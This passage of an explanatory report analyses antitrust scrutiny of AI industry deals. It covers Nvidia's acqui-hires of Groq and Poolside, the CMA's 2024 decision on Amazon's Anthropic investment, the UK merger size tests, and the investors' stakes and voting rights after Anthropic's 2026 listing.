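Large technology companies continued to make such deals, often called "acqui-hires" or "reverse acqui-hires". In 2025 Google hired the two co-founders of Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, and members of its research team. On 24 December 2025 Nvidia announced a much larger deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, gave its price as $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes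 Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gave $17 billion.

Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq* reported that Nvidia and Groq did not submit their deal for competition review. Groq remained a separate company, as Inflection had.

In January 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said his agency was starting to examine acqui-hires to make sure they were not an attempt to get around merger review, according to LexisNexis' *US FTC to scrutinise Big Tech's talent acquisition deals*. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) then urged both US merger regulators not to let such deals escape the usual checks, citing Windsurf and Groq.

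The other regulator, the Justice Department, had opened an investigation into the Groq deal soon after its announcement. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the New York Times, that the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information and was examining whether the company had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The investigation was still open then. Nvidia called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

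According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, the US Justice Department will probably have difficulty proving its case. Nvidia can reply that the licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that engineers are free to change jobs. Microsoft made much the same arguments to the CMA and lost, but this is of limited help to American officials because they work under different law. Nvidia also appears to have hired a smaller part of Groq than Microsoft did of Inflection. The department could seek fines, but The Next Web thinks it is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal.

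The same article suggests that a licence followed by a round of hiring may fall outside the EU's definition of a merger. In its statement on Inflection, however, the Commission treated such a combination as a concentration. It lacked the power to review the deal because the deal was too small.

Nvidia used the structure again despite the American investigation. In August 2026, it agreed to pay the AI developer Poolside $6 billion to license its software for building models, and to hire 109 of Poolside's staff. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that the letter on the deal states that it is not an acquisition.

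## Why Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell outside the rules

Amazon had much closer ties to Anthropic than Microsoft had to Mistral, so there was a stronger argument that Amazon had influence over Anthropic. But the CMA did not decide that question. It closed the case on 27 September 2024 solely because the deal did not meet the size tests for a merger review.

### The deal the CMA reviewed

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in two instalments, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. In return it received notes convertible into non-voting shares. The CMA also described three commercial agreements:

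- Anthropic made Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), its primary cloud provider for certain workloads. It would build and run future models on Amazon's own chips, Trainium and Inferentia, and help to develop later versions of them.
- Anthropic promised to offer its current and future models on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from various developers.
- Anthropic licensed its models to Amazon for use in Amazon's own products and services.

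None of these agreements was exclusive, and Anthropic also sold its models through Google's cloud. But a developer can depend on a supplier without an exclusive contract. The CMA redacted the best measure of that dependence, the share of Anthropic's compute that came from AWS in 2023.

Amazon also gained the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about such issues with the company. It disclosed these rights on 18 April 2024 in reply to a letter from the CMA, six days before the CMA invited public comment.

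According to the CMA's September summary of the decision, Anthropic also had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a certain period. The CMA blanked out those words in the same paragraph of the full text, which it published on 17 October. It also blanked out one whole item in the full text's list of Amazon's rights, which may be the same right. The CMA made its deletions at the companies' request, to protect commercial confidentiality.

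Under the terms in the summary, Amazon could not stop a sale of Anthropic or force Anthropic to accept Amazon's offer. But the right might discourage other buyers, because preparing a bid is expensive and Amazon would have a chance to beat it. The right is better evidence that Amazon wanted to keep Anthropic away from a rival than that Amazon could steer Anthropic's commercial policy.

### Why the deal failed both size tests

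The CMA's mergers intelligence staff had thought there was a reasonable chance that the partnership was a merger and harmed competition. The formal inquiry opened on 8 August, PYMNTS reported. In its decision, the CMA repeated its point from the Mistral case that compute and distribution agreements could contribute to material influence, and added that rights to consult and advise could too. Amazon maintained throughout that it had no such influence. The CMA did not have to decide whether it did, because the deal met neither size test.

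The deal did not meet the turnover test because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million in its last financial year. The CMA redacted the actual figure. Turnover is a poor measure of a young AI developer's importance, since investors pay for what they expect it to earn later. The size of Amazon's $4 billion investment did not affect the result, because the UK, unlike Germany, has no test based on the value of a deal.

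The share of supply test gave the CMA more discretion, since it could choose which goods or services to count. Amazon and Anthropic said they did not reach the required 25%. The CMA tried various ways of describing and measuring what they both supplied, using information from both companies and from third parties, but found no basis on which the deal met the test.

The CMA did not publish the descriptions it tried or the shares it found, so outsiders cannot check this result, but it is plausible. Amazon's large cloud business did not help bring the deal within the rules, because Anthropic bought cloud computing and did not sell it. Both companies developed foundation models, but Amazon's Titan models had far less reach than ChatGPT, whose share had brought the Inflection deal within the rules. According to the CMA's figures in the Inflection case, Claude received no more than 10% of UK visits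 to chatbot websites in April 2024.

The old tests were badly suited to deals between a supplier and its customer. Such a deal can raise competition concerns, for instance if a cloud provider favours its partner over other developers that need the same chips. But a dominant cloud provider's investment in a developer could still fail the share of supply test if the developer did not sell cloud services and had few UK customers.

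### What American officials found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which gives more detail on the contracts.

The staff found that the cloud companies had gained significant equity, some revenue-sharing rights and, "to varying degrees", rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. In some cases a cloud company could influence the developer through board seats or consultation. The agreements also left open the possibility of a cloud company later buying its partner outright, which is consistent with the counteroffer right in the CMA's summary.

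The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so some of the money came back to the investor as sales. The staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it might reduce the cloud company's potential losses.

The staff were also concerned that developers could find it hard to change suppliers, because contracts can commit them to one cloud and technical barriers can make it harder to move. The cloud companies could also obtain information that others lacked, such as a partner's finances, customer usage and methods of developing models, and might use it to build competing products.

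These findings make it more plausible that a cloud contract could give an investor influence, since the CMA considers whether a developer has become dependent on its supplier. But they do not show that Amazon had influence over Anthropic. The FTC's staff combined or anonymised much of the evidence and warned that each term might not apply to every partnership. For example, the reference to board seats cannot apply to Amazon if the company was right that it had no director or observer on Anthropic's board. The staff also said they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis, and they took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

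### Would the deal pass the new size tests?

The UK changed its size tests in January 2025, three months after the decision. The amended Enterprise Act, in *Part 3 Mergers*, sets the turnover test at £100 million, which makes that test harder to meet. But the reform also added a third route, known as the hybrid test. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) sets out its conditions:

- One firm supplies or buys at least 33% of some good or service in the UK, or in a substantial part of it, and has UK turnover above £350 million.
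- The other firm has a link to the UK, for example because it is a UK entity or has activities there.

The hybrid test can apply even when the two firms sell different things and the deal increases neither firm's share. According to Chambers, it appears to be meant for "killer acquisitions" and for deals between firms that do not compete directly, such as a supplier and its customer.

Amazon would meet the turnover condition even if the UK accounted for only one-thousandth of its 2023 worldwide turnover of $575 billion. The 33% condition is less certain, but the CMA would no longer have to find a product that Anthropic also sells. It could look at cloud computing or Amazon's many lines of online retail, and would probably find one where Amazon's share was high enough. Anthropic already had sales in the UK in 2023, which should establish the necessary link.

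The 2024 deal would therefore probably have met the hybrid test, had the test existed. This is an inference from Amazon's size and the wording of the test, and the CMA has made no such finding. The CMA would still have had to show that Amazon had at least material influence over Anthropic. Its later decision on Google's stake in Anthropic suggests that this would have been difficult, though Amazon supplied more of Anthropic's compute than Google did.

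Anthropic's growth has probably made the hybrid test unnecessary for any future case. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) links to Rijo's earlier report that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If 1% of that came from the UK, Anthropic would have earned well over £100 million there in six months. The CMA uses turnover from the last financial year, so a deal reviewed once the 2026 accounts are complete would very likely meet the ordinary turnover test.

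The tests may soon change again. In January 2026 the government proposed closed lists of the criteria the CMA may use to calculate shares of supply, for both the older test and the hybrid one. It also proposed closed lists of the factors that can establish material influence or de facto control, and wanted to replace the independent panels that decide phase 2 cases with committees of the CMA's board. The government confirmed these reforms in May 2026, according to The Global Legal Post, which expected legislation to follow.

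Closed lists would make the rules more predictable for companies, and unpredictability was one of the main complaints about the Mistral case. But if the list for material influence omitted compute contracts and consultation rights, the CMA could lose the power to examine a relationship like Amazon's with Anthropic, however large Anthropic's UK sales became. A narrow list for share of supply could also rule out measures such as the website visits that the CMA used in the Inflection case.

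### Amazon's financial stake

On 22 November 2024, eight weeks after the CMA's decision, Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic, doubling its investment to $8 billion. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and said it might invest up to $20 billion more over time, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* cited Amazon's quarterly filing in reporting that the company invested $10 billion during the second quarter. This probably includes the $5 billion from April, because adding $10 billion to the earlier $8 billion gives about $18 billion, the total in other reports.

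The value of the investment rose much faster than the amount Amazon put in. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's April filing valued its holdings at about $74 billion, made up of $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock. By the June filing the total had reached $190.4 billion, according to the investment site INDmoney. Amazon's results announcement, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, shows $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations in the second quarter, mostly from Anthropic. That was almost twice the $27.5 billion it earned from its operations.

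Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the following figures from the final prospectus and the offer price:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | about $161 billion | about $147 billion |
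| Votes attached to those shares | None | None |
| Anthropic's minimum spending commitment | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

Google's stake includes shares that it bought for $10 billion at the time of the listing.

Amazon's stake could grow further without new investment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, explained that Amazon's notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Only 293 million of those shares were issued at the listing, because the contract blocks conversions that would take Amazon above 12% of Anthropic, a cap Amazon could have waived but chose not to. Its reported stake is already above 12%, so the contract presumably uses a broader count of shares. The remaining notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic repays any unconverted notes in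 cash when they fall due. If all the notes had converted, Amazon would have owned 23.6% of Anthropic.

### Anthropic's commercial dependence

Anthropic's spending commitments are better evidence of how much it needs Amazon than the size of Amazon's stake, because Anthropic must pay at least those amounts even if it uses less computing power than planned. The commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year. Amazon also said in its first-quarter results that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of capacity on Trainium chips, which Amazon both designs and supplies.

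However, Amazon is one of several very large suppliers to Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment to Google is larger than its commitment to Amazon and averages about $16.5 billion a year. It also owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 and must pay the chip company Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In the Google case, the CMA gave weight to a similar argument about multiple suppliers but did not treat it as conclusive.

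Anthropic also relies on the cloud companies to reach customers. Lichtenberg reported that sales through their marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through an existing cloud account, made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 but about 44% between January and September 2026. The 44% covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft together. Amazon has said that more than 100,000 organisations run Claude on Bedrock, but that number does not show how much they spend or how many would follow Anthropic elsewhere.

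Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies were at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that they might put their own need for compute first. They can also see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic considers the risk serious enough to disclose, but companies list serious risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that Amazon has used its position against Anthropic.

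Amazon's funding terms also matter because a company that needs its investor's next payment may change its plans to get it. Rijo found that Anthropic's contracts make some of Amazon's and Google's money conditional on milestones. Anthropic withheld the capacity figures for Amazon and the revenue targets for Google. As with the CMA's published decision, outsiders can see that conditions exist but cannot tell how demanding they are.

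### Who controls the votes

Amazon has far less formal power than its stake suggests. It holds Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to list its shares, describes two other classes that decide who runs the company:

- The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company they organised. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.
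- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds Class T shares, which generally let it elect and remove a majority of the board.

If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each, but Amazon cannot use those votes itself. Even if all its notes converted and its stake reached 23.6%, its shares would give it no say in choosing the board.

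This arrangement makes a finding of de facto control very unlikely, because Amazon would have to dictate policy to a board and founders it cannot remove. Amazon could still have material influence, which does not depend on votes, through its computing power, money or rights to consult and advise. The size of the relationship gives the CMA much more reason to examine this than it had in 2024, but the companies would also have a stronger defence because Anthropic has other suppliers and investors.

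### Whether the CMA could review the partnership again

It is unclear whether the CMA has looked at the partnership again since 2024. The lack of an announcement would not prove that it hasn't, because the CMA often begins its enquiries in private. It wrote to Amazon about this partnership on 8 April 2024, more than two weeks before it invited public comments.

The 2024 decision does not prevent another review, because it rested on the information available at the time. But the CMA could not review the original investment again, because the four-month limit has passed. It would need a more recent change that gave Amazon material influence for the first time or raised its influence to a higher level. The conversion of notes into shares at the listing probably would not qualify, because the new shares carry no votes.

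The 2026 contracts are a better basis for a review. Amazon announced its new investment in April, so the CMA may already be too late to act on the terms that became public then. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying agreements until 26 October. If they contain important rights that the April announcements left out, the CMA could argue that its four-month period for referring the deal began in October, much as it relied on an unpublished side letter in the Google case. It would then have until late February 2027 to refer the partnership to phase 2, unless the law allowed an extension.
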